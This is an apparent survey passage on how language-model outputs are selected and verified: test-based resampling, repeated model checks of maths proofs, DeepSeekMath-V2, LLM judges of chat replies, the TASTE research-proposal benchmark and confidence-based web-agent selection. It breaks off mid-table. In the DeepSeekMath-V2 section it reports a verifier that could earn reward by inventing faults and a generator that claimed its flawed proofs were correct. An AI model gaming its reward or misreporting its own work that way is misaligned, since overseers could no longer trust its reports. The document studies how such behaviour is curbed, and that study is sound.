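Programs seem easier to verify because one can run tests on them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, the share of tasks for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same tests select the program and grade it, so a faulty program that passes them is counted as correct.

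In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the few tests in the programming benchmark HumanEval as the verifier, and the much larger set in HumanEval+ to decide whether a program was really correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. HumanEval's tests for this task contained only whole numbers, so they missed a faulty program that converted decimals to whole numbers.

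Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set. For some, the share was so high that even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share of faulty programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, because the first few attempts solve the easy tasks and leave the hard ones, where p is low and the formula gives a lower limit. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the trade-off between the benefit of returning a correct program and the harm of returning a faulty one for four models. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four. When the harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

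Those models are out of date, but the argument still applies. A better model raises p and a better verifier lowers f, and both raise the limit without removing it. Wrongly rejecting correct programs is less serious, because the system can usually keep generating programs until a correct one passes. It is still common. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

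### 200 candidates with 50 checks each

A selector can rank accepted candidates by having the verifier check each one many times. Each candidate's score is the share of favourable verdicts, and the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. Its accuracy then depends on how often a wrong candidate gets a top score, which may happen much less often than a wrong candidate passing a single check.

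*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested repeated verification with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each solution up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and decided whether the final answer was correct.

If the three best candidates scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs. It found the points where two solutions diverged and decided which solution was right at each point. The model repeated every comparison 100 times, and the selector returned the candidate that won the most pairings. The table shows the number of problems solved.

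| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Repeated checks only | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Repeated checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Oracle selector | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

The full method beat the vote on all four benchmarks and closed between 20% and 57% of the gap to the oracle. It also beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 39 problems on MATH and by one to four on each of the other three. Each figure comes from a single run because the method takes so much compute, and the lead over the vote on AIME is only four problems.

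On MATH, the repeated checks alone did worse than the vote. The three best candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores hardly separated them, and it took the comparisons to solve ten more problems. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. As the number of candidates grew from two to eight, the share of questions with a tie for the top score rose from 56% to 93%. A selector that only scored candidates separately recovered less and less of the available gain, while one that compared pairs still recovered 77% to 80% of it.

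Verification can identify a correct answer that voting would miss. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the triples of non-negative whole numbers that satisfy two equations, and the correct answer is 601. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave 601. The solution with 601 scored 0.98, while the answer 1 scored 0.36. The highest score for any wrong answer was 0.76.

### Do larger pools make verification easier?

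Zhao and colleagues found that the selector became more accurate as the pool of candidates grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong candidates that could fool the verifier. They looked only at questions with at least one correct candidate, so rising coverage could not explain the result. They call this implicit scaling, and they attribute it to a larger pool being more likely to contain a rigorous, clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify than a correct solution with gaps.

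The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure solution quality separately. Accuracy would also rise if the best correct candidates scored higher than the best wrong ones for some other reason. Accuracy can also fall as the pool grows, as it did beyond 400 candidates with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021. Iyengar's analysis allows for both outcomes. When a selector takes the highest-scoring candidate, its accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates among those with top scores as the pool becomes very large. This share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates, depending on whether correct or wrong candidates are more common at the very top.

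The quality of each check also matters. Zhao and colleagues tested their instructions on 120 solutions to six AIME problems. Even after 20 checks per solution, the verifier rejected 7% of correct solutions and accepted 7% of incorrect ones. Without the step of rewriting the solution as a formal-looking proof, these rates were 11% and 12%. If one candidate in ten were correct, a random choice among the candidates accepted at the 7% error rates would be correct at most about 60% of the time. Ranking candidates by score and comparing the highest-scoring ones is meant to improve on random choice.

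Checking 200 solutions 50 times each, at about 13,000 tokens per check, takes 130 million tokens for one AIME problem, which cost around $650 at the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would cut this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would cut it to $12. When Flash checked Pro's solutions in tests, the system solved seven AIME problems instead of eight. It solved 456 MATH problems instead of 467, which is fewer than the vote solved.

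Iyengar compared several fixed rules for dividing compute between candidates and checks, such as always using the strongest model, and each scored at least 2.5 points below the best allocation in at least one setting. A method that first estimated p, t and f from a small set of labelled questions stayed within 0.8 points of the best allocation.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs

Checking the final answer is not enough when the task is to prove a theorem, because there may be no final answer to vote on, and a solution can reach a true conclusion through faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to check them. DeepSeek released the model in November 2025.

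They first trained a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs for training. If the verifier's score is s′ and the mathematician's is s, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

so giving 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns half the reward.

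This reward has a loophole. The verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while describing a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's report and checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of such reports. Its own rating then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

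$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_format is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a report that gives the correct score but supports it with an invented fault can now receive a reward of zero.

The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier thus improved the reasons the verifier gave for its scores, but the size of this improvement is hard to judge from these figures, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

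### Rewarding a model for admitting mistakes

The model that writes the proofs, the generator, also has to assess them. Before special training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

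R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment. It is calculated the same way as the verifier's reward, from the accuracy of the score and the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the generator's reward in four cases, assuming the verifier scores the proof accurately and the meta-verifier gives the highest rating to every accurate assessment.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
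|---|---|---|
| Complete | Finds no faults | 1 |
| Complete | Reports a fatal flaw | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Describes the flaw accurately | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Finds no faults | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward for describing the flaw in its solution than for claiming the solution is correct, and a still higher reward if it can fix the flaw.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. At first, mathematicians labelled these with the help of several verifier reports per proof. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians. It collected many reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier check the reported faults. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of serious faults, and a score of 1 if it confirmed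 no reports. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. However, a proof whose only faults are ones the verifier always misses would get a score of 1, so training on these labels can't teach the verifier to find such faults and may reinforce its tendency to miss them.

### Choosing and improving proofs at test time

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and has the model check each one 64 times. It then repeats these steps:

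1. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. Pair each proof with eight of its reports, preferring those that describe faults.
3. Have the model write a revised proof for each pair, which gives up to 512 new proofs.

The process stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The same model writes, checks and revises.

Requiring 64 favourable verdicts is very strict. A correct proof with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. Even at 99%, it would pass all of them only 53% of the time. Revision makes the rule workable, because the model can rewrite the passages that prompt objections until hardly any objections remain. The system therefore does more than select, since the proof it returns may not have been among the first 64 proofs.

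Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs for three competitions.

| Competition | Problems solved completely | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the unsolved ones the model typically identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that unanimous checks by a specially trained model can be reliable on competition problems. However, there were only 24 problems, and Shao and colleagues don't report how many wrong proofs passed all 64 checks, or how well the system would have done with fewer checks.

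In a separate experiment, the model developed 32 proofs independently for each of 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, then selected the one it had scored highest. The selected proofs were clearly better than the average of the 32. This is weaker evidence than the competition results, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and that verifier had helped train the model to assess itself.

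### AdvancedMathBench: flawed proofs that pass

Models without such special training are much less reliable verifiers of advanced proofs. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for university and doctoral-level problems. Experts judged each proof and marked any errors. The table shows how several leading models from mid-2026 judged the same proofs, basing each verdict on a single check. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model's explanation also agrees with the experts'.

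| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted only 27%, but it also rejected a fifth of the valid ones, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or unusual notation as a serious error. With these rates, the formula gives a limit of 75% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Claude if half the candidates are correct, and 25% and 15% if only a tenth are.

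These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which an automatic verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed. However, a selector's hardest choices will often be among such proofs.

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. This may not matter for discarding bad proofs, but it matters a great deal in a system like DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses the explanation to revise the proof. If the explanation describes an error that isn't there, the model could rewrite a sound passage and leave the real mistake in place.

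A model's skill at proving theorems only partly predicted its skill at checking proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, better provers rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 seldom left gaps or incomplete arguments in its own proofs but often missed them in other proofs.

### What eight unanimous checks add

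Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, using experts' verdicts and explanations. The final version checks each proof eight separate times and accepts it only if it passes every time. They took this rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which argues that a check that reports an error is more informative than one that reports none. The following results are for 94 proofs that the verifier had not seen in training.

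| | One check | Eight checks, all must accept | Eight checks if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 23.0% | 15.0% | less than 0.001% |

The last column is the one-check rates raised to the eighth power. Both actual rates fell much less. The rule still removed about a third of the false acceptances and lost few valid proofs, which raises the limit from 78% to 84% if half the candidates are correct. But most of the invalid proofs that passed one check passed all eight, so further checks of the same kind would probably catch few of them.

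*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* found that examining the details of a proof was more efficient than repeatedly reviewing the whole. Training the verifier also helped in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where rewarding it for correct explanations as well as correct verdicts raised its rejection of invalid proofs from 67.3% to 72.1%. This differs from DeepSeek's finding that better explanations left verdicts equally accurate, but on a test of 94 proofs the improvement amounts to a handful of cases at most.

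### Proofs that a program can check

If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the previous ones. The program rejects invalid proofs, so f is zero and the limit is 100%. A system can keep sampling until a proof passes. Brown and colleagues therefore treated coverage on 130 formal problems as the success rate, because the checker identifies a correct proof whenever the samples include one.

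A judge's opinion adds nothing when the checker can be run on every candidate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a selector from language models and didn't show it the checker's verdicts. On a set of difficult formal problems, the selector raised accuracy from 19.5% to 25.0%, but returning any proof that passed the checker would have given 32.3%.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If a mistranslated problem requires a number to be both even and odd, any conclusion about that number can be proved, and the checker will accept a proof that is irrelevant to the original problem. A person or a model still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original, but one judgment is enough for all the candidates.

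## Choosing between open-ended answers: chat replies and research proposals

A program can check a Lean proof or compare two final numbers, but it can't determine whether one chat reply is more helpful than another. Open-ended questions often have several acceptable answers of differing quality, so the selector has to find the best candidate instead of a correct one. Testing the selector requires a measure of quality, usually ratings by people or another model. If the selector's choice doesn't match the ratings, either may be wrong.

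### GPT-5 as a judge of chat replies

Landesberg tested such a selector on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of different chatbots. Each prompt had four replies. Two came from the model Llama 3.3 70B under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored the replies one at a time, and the selector returned the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. Landesberg measured quality using the dataset's reference label for each reply, a number between 0 and 1.

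| Measure | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the labels, all replies | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the labels, replies to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of replies with equal scores | 66.5% |
| Prompts where the selector picked the best reply | 31.6% |
| Recovery over random choice | 21.0% |

Random choice would pick the best of four replies 25% of the time, so choosing by GPT-5's scores improved on it by less than seven percentage points. The recovery figure looks somewhat better because it also gives credit for returning the second-best reply instead of the worst.

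### The prompt part and the candidate part of a score

To explain the gap between the two correlations, Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here μ is the average score of replies to prompt x, and ε is how far reply i's score is above or below that average. The reference labels split in the same way. A selector only compares replies to the same prompt, which share the same μ, so only ε can affect its choice. But the correlation over all replies depends on both parts.

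In one of Landesberg's examples, four replies have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the selector picks at random and gets a quality of about 0.74 on average, while an oracle selector gets 0.90. The judge's scores can still correlate highly with quality over many prompts if they follow the average quality of the replies to each prompt.

The prompt part accounts for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, these figures imply that the candidate part contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5's scores were shuffled at random among the replies to each prompt, the overall correlation would still be about 0.41.

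GPT-5's scores also understated the differences between replies. When one reply to a prompt was 10 points better than another on a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored it only 1.8 points higher on average. Since GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, differences that small often became ties. When the scores differed, the better reply had the higher score 67.6% of the time. With ties included and each counted as a coin toss, the figure was 55.2%.

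The results also depend heavily on which replies are tested. The dataset includes a fifth, deliberately bad reply to each prompt, but the main test leaves it out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar replies apart. A judge's published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the replies differed.

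Candidates that all come from one model are probably more alike than these four. In a pilot with 24 prompts and several replies from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four replies only 27.4% of the time and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the exact figures are very uncertain, but they are a reason not to rely on the overall correlation when choosing among one model's replies, which is the most common use of such a selector.

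### Asking for a direct comparison

If GPT-5 can detect differences between replies that its scores are too coarse to show, asking it which of two replies is better should reveal them. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Score each reply separately | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Compare the two replies | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The best evidence for the explanation comes from 3,662 pairs in which the two replies had equal scores but different labels. When GPT-5 compared them directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So it could often tell which reply was better even though it had scored them the same. Over all the pairs, accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with similar labels to 94.1% for pairs with very different labels.

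The recovery figures are too high for both methods, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs set an ordinary reply against a deliberately bad one, and both methods got nearly all of these right. However, these easy pairs can't explain the improvement. If both methods got every easy pair right and separate scoring did no better than chance on the rest, the easy pairs would account for all of separate scoring's 21.1%. Direct comparison would still recover (61.2 − 21.1)/(100 − 21.1), or about 51%, on the remaining pairs.

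It is less clear whether comparison helps with four candidates. For 3,741 prompts, Landesberg combined the available comparisons into a ranking of the four replies. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, and the rate of picking the best reply rose from 31.8% to 40.8%. But only about one prompt (0.02%) had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats this result as exploratory. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair among four replies, and the evaluation accounted for the tokens used. Full pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring, both with GPT-4.1 mini and in a small test with GPT-5. Direct comparison is therefore a well-supported way to choose between two replies, but anyone choosing among four should test it first.

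Landesberg also tested rounding the scores to 20 levels, but GPT-5 had used only about 20 levels in the first place, so rounding removed almost no detail. The fact that recovery did not change is therefore weak evidence that, as Landesberg suggests, coarse scores are not the whole problem.

Landesberg also used the comparisons to test ways of measuring GPT-5's confidence. Asking for the probability that reply A is better than reply B gave a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. When a system can get reference labels for only some prompts, it has to choose which ones to label. A small gap between the scores was a poor sign that a prompt needed a label. Disagreement between repeated judgments was a better sign, but using it captured only about 26% of the benefit of an ideal choice.

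### Other judges

Landesberg also had five other models score replies to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all replies | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts for every judge, but the judges differed greatly. GPT-5.2 recovered more by scoring four candidates one at a time than GPT-5 did by comparing two, so separate scoring is not always a weak method. These models are all old now, so the table is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how well current judges perform.

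As a rule of thumb, Landesberg estimates that recovering half the gap with four candidates requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters requires about 0.76. The first figure fits Claude Sonnet 4 well, but the rule is too optimistic for weaker judges. By this rule, a correlation of 0.17 should be enough to recover 25% of the gap, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%.

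Recalibrating the scores doesn't help a selector. Landesberg adjusted each judge's scores to fit the labels without changing their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery slightly, by 0.3 points, so a team that tracked only the correlation would wrongly think its selector had improved.

### The pull of longer answers

Length bias is a judge's tendency to rate a longer answer more highly because of its length. It is hard to measure because a longer answer may also contain more useful information. Even a mild bias can affect selection, since a larger pool of candidates offers more extreme lengths. Suppose reply lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and all replies score equally. A selector that breaks ties by picking the longest reply would return about 400 words on average with four candidates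 and about 530 with 64.

Landesberg tested whether reply length could improve the judges' scores. Using it in the recalibration raised the overall correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points on average, but when two replies had different scores, the better one had the higher score 3.7 points less often. Landesberg explains that length broke ties without tracking quality. That can't be the full explanation, because the selector already broke ties at random, and replacing one arbitrary choice with another shouldn't raise recovery, so length probably contained a little information about quality. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the figure now includes pairs that used to be tied, which are harder to judge.

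This test measures whether length predicts quality, not how strongly the judges favour long replies. One can check a selector for length bias by comparing the average length of the replies it picks with that of the replies people rate highest.

### TASTE: proposals for AI safety research

Research proposals are harder to judge than most chat replies, because a judge has to predict whether the proposed work would be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

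They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have prompted it. One question, for example, asks what research would help when defences score well on a security benchmark but fail against new kinds of attack. After removing weak questions and adding some of their own, Baig and colleagues had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of selections reduced them to three:

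1. A model judge kept the best proposal from each group of four, which left 20.
2. An AI agent chose three of these for variety and for their similarity to proposals written by people, with some human feedback on variety.
3. Opus 4.6 rewrote each of the three ten times, and a model judge picked the best version.

The final proposals had fewer than 300 words each, so their length could reveal little. But this procedure is itself a selector with a model as judge, so it may have removed many of the quality differences that models can detect. That would make the remaining choices especially hard for models.

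Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the 135 proposals. Four of them read the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

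The table shows how often their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

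Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when researchers were strongly confident afterwards, and that result is based on fewer than 20 pairs. Averaging two partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57% agreement, so the discussion did more than cancel out random errors.

Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%) or weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently (21%), and more careful reading wouldn't settle these disagreements.

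The benchmark uses only preferences given with strong confidence after the discussion, with scores at least two points apart. It includes pairs of proposals for different questions, which are far more numerous than pairs for the same question. These criteria left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared in 21 to 40 pairs each. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs reduced the set to 92 pairs involving 50 proposals.

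Researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. For most pairs of proposals from different questions, Baig and colleagues estimated agreement indirectly. They drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person behind the label, then checked which score was higher. Researchers agreed with the labels on 83% of the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

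### How the models did

The models read the researchers' instructions and estimated the probability that the first proposal had received the higher score. Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original question. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of 19 models, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Some models that are strong at other tasks, including Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, did no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

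With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If 19 people tossed a coin for each pair, one would expect the best of them to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the range of the models' scores. The ranking is therefore close to meaningless.

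There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it reached 69% when it could see the questions. Random guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand attempts, so being the best of 19 doesn't easily explain the result. However, the pairs overlap, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

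Fable 5 did only a little better when it compared the proposals directly than when it scored them one at a time, where its scores implied the right preference for 58% of pairs. GPT-5 had difficulty with chat replies partly because its scores were too coarse. Baig and colleagues asked for scores to two decimal places, which should leave few ties, so Fable 5's difficulty seems to be in judging which research proposal is better.

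Newer models didn't consistently score higher, so better general ability has evidently not led to clear progress on this benchmark. The oldest model tested, Haiku 4.5 from October 2025, got 56%, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 51%. With 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% to be clearly worse than chance, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% doesn't by itself show that its judgment is worse than guessing.

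### Two proposals for the same question

A selector normally chooses between answers to the same question, but only 18 of the 92 pairs are of this kind. Researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs. When shown the question, Fable 5 got only 31% right, and all 19 models averaged about 33%. As with GPT-5 and the chat replies, results from a mixture of questions overstated how well the models choose between answers to the same question.

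The models seem to have failed mainly because they used different criteria from the researchers. Baig and colleagues told both groups not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, since all the proposals did so well enough. Even so, the models gave fit to the question as their main reason in 42% of their justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, but only brought them close to chance. The average over all 19 models was 47%, so the models still couldn't reliably pick the better proposal without the question. In most real uses, a selector should care whether an answer fits the question, so part of this failure comes from an unusual rule. There were also only 18 pairs, so each one changes a model's accuracy by more than five points.

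Models and researchers also favored different qualities in proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, and separately which was more novel. They then measured how strongly these ratings correlated with the models' preferences and with the researchers' labels.

| Model's rating | Correlation with its own preferences | Correlation with researchers' labels |
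|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models tended to choose proposals they rated as important, but their importance ratings hardly matched the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings matched those preferences better, yet were almost unrelated to the models' choices. A selector might therefore work better if it asked a model about separate qualities and combined the answers, rather than asking which proposal is best. This would need testing on new pairs, since these correlations all come from the same 92 pairs.

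### Do the labels measure quality?

Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), so a model's score depends heavily on whether it shares their preferences. A few proposals also have a large influence. Excluding pairs that contain any of the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs. On these, Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at about 70%, and Fable 5 scored 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is well within the margin of error.

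The human figure of 77% applies to unusually clear cases, because the benchmark contains only pairs on which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Baig and colleagues chose these filters because they raised agreement. On an ordinary pair of proposals for the same question, two researchers who hadn't conferred agreed only about half the time. Filtering is still reasonable, since a benchmark needs labels that other experts would accept, but a model that matches researchers on TASTE might be of little use for the closer decisions that make up most of the work.

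The researchers also had an advantage because they could discuss the proposals with a colleague and change their minds, while each model answered alone. The models' scores depended on the prompt. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when it was asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's rating. Kimi K3 reached 66% after reading examples of the researchers' ratings and comments. These changes are not much larger than the sampling error, and other models got worse with the same prompts, so the results don't show which prompt is best.

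A more basic objection is that a researcher's preference is only a stand-in for quality. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results, so a model that disagrees with a label could be right. Other benchmarks use different measures, which have their own weaknesses. *TastyBench* has models predict which of two papers will gather citations faster, a measure its creators suspect is flawed. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compare proposals that models write from the literature up to 2025 with the work researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but were far behind on concrete approaches. This measure would penalise a good idea that nobody pursued.

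*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental results directly. A model designs a series of experiments for a given research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best human expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result doesn't contradict TASTE, because in TasteVal the problem is fixed and the model learns from each result, while a model choosing between proposals has to judge without that feedback.

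People also find it hard to choose between research proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the two they considered best, and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The reviewers, who didn't know that a model had written these two, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

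## Picking the most confident agent: web research and group problem solving

A web-research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and gives an answer. The questions researchers use to test these agents usually have a single short answer, such as a name or a year. One attempt can take dozens of searches, and by the end the agent may be able to judge whether it found the answer. With little extra computation, a system can use this judgment to choose among several attempts. It has the agent state its confidence after each one and returns the answer with the highest confidence. The multi-agent system in *AgentFugue* (2026) chooses its answer this way by default.

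The usual test for such agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has about 1,200 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

### Picking one of 16 attempts

The best BrowseComp scores rose from about 30% to over 90% in ten months, so *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder benchmark. Its 544 questions come from the links between Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects. Many pages meet any one condition in a question, so an agent has to rule out a lot of candidates. GPT-5.5 scored highest of eleven models, at 34.7%.

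The comparison of selection methods used 16 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at every question. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of questions, which is the score an oracle selector would get. The answer with the highest stated confidence was right on 24.6% of questions, more than either a majority vote or a vote weighted by confidence. That is 64% of the oracle's score, and it closes 53% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle. Unlike a vote, this method can return a correct answer that only one attempt found.

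The confidence values were far too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a calibration error of 48%, and errors across the eleven models ranged from 31% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 76% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking. These figures are noisy because some replies left out the confidence value. Selection still worked because it depends only on the order of the confidence values.

### Retrying until the agent is confident

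An agent's confidence can also be used to decide whether to make another attempt. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer BrowseComp questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence was too high, with answers at 90 to 94 right at most 53.33% of the time, but it still tracked accuracy. Answers below 70 were almost never right, while those above 95 were right more than twice as often as the average answer. The prompt may explain part of this pattern. The agent must assume that every question has an answer and may not report that it found none, so a low number is its only way to signal a failed search.

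BrowseConf stops as soon as an attempt reaches a confidence threshold, and otherwise tries again, up to ten times. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the most confident answer. The threshold is the lowest confidence level at or above which answers to a separate set of questions are more accurate than average by a chosen margin. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp and the average number of attempts per question.

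| Method | gpt-oss-120b | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
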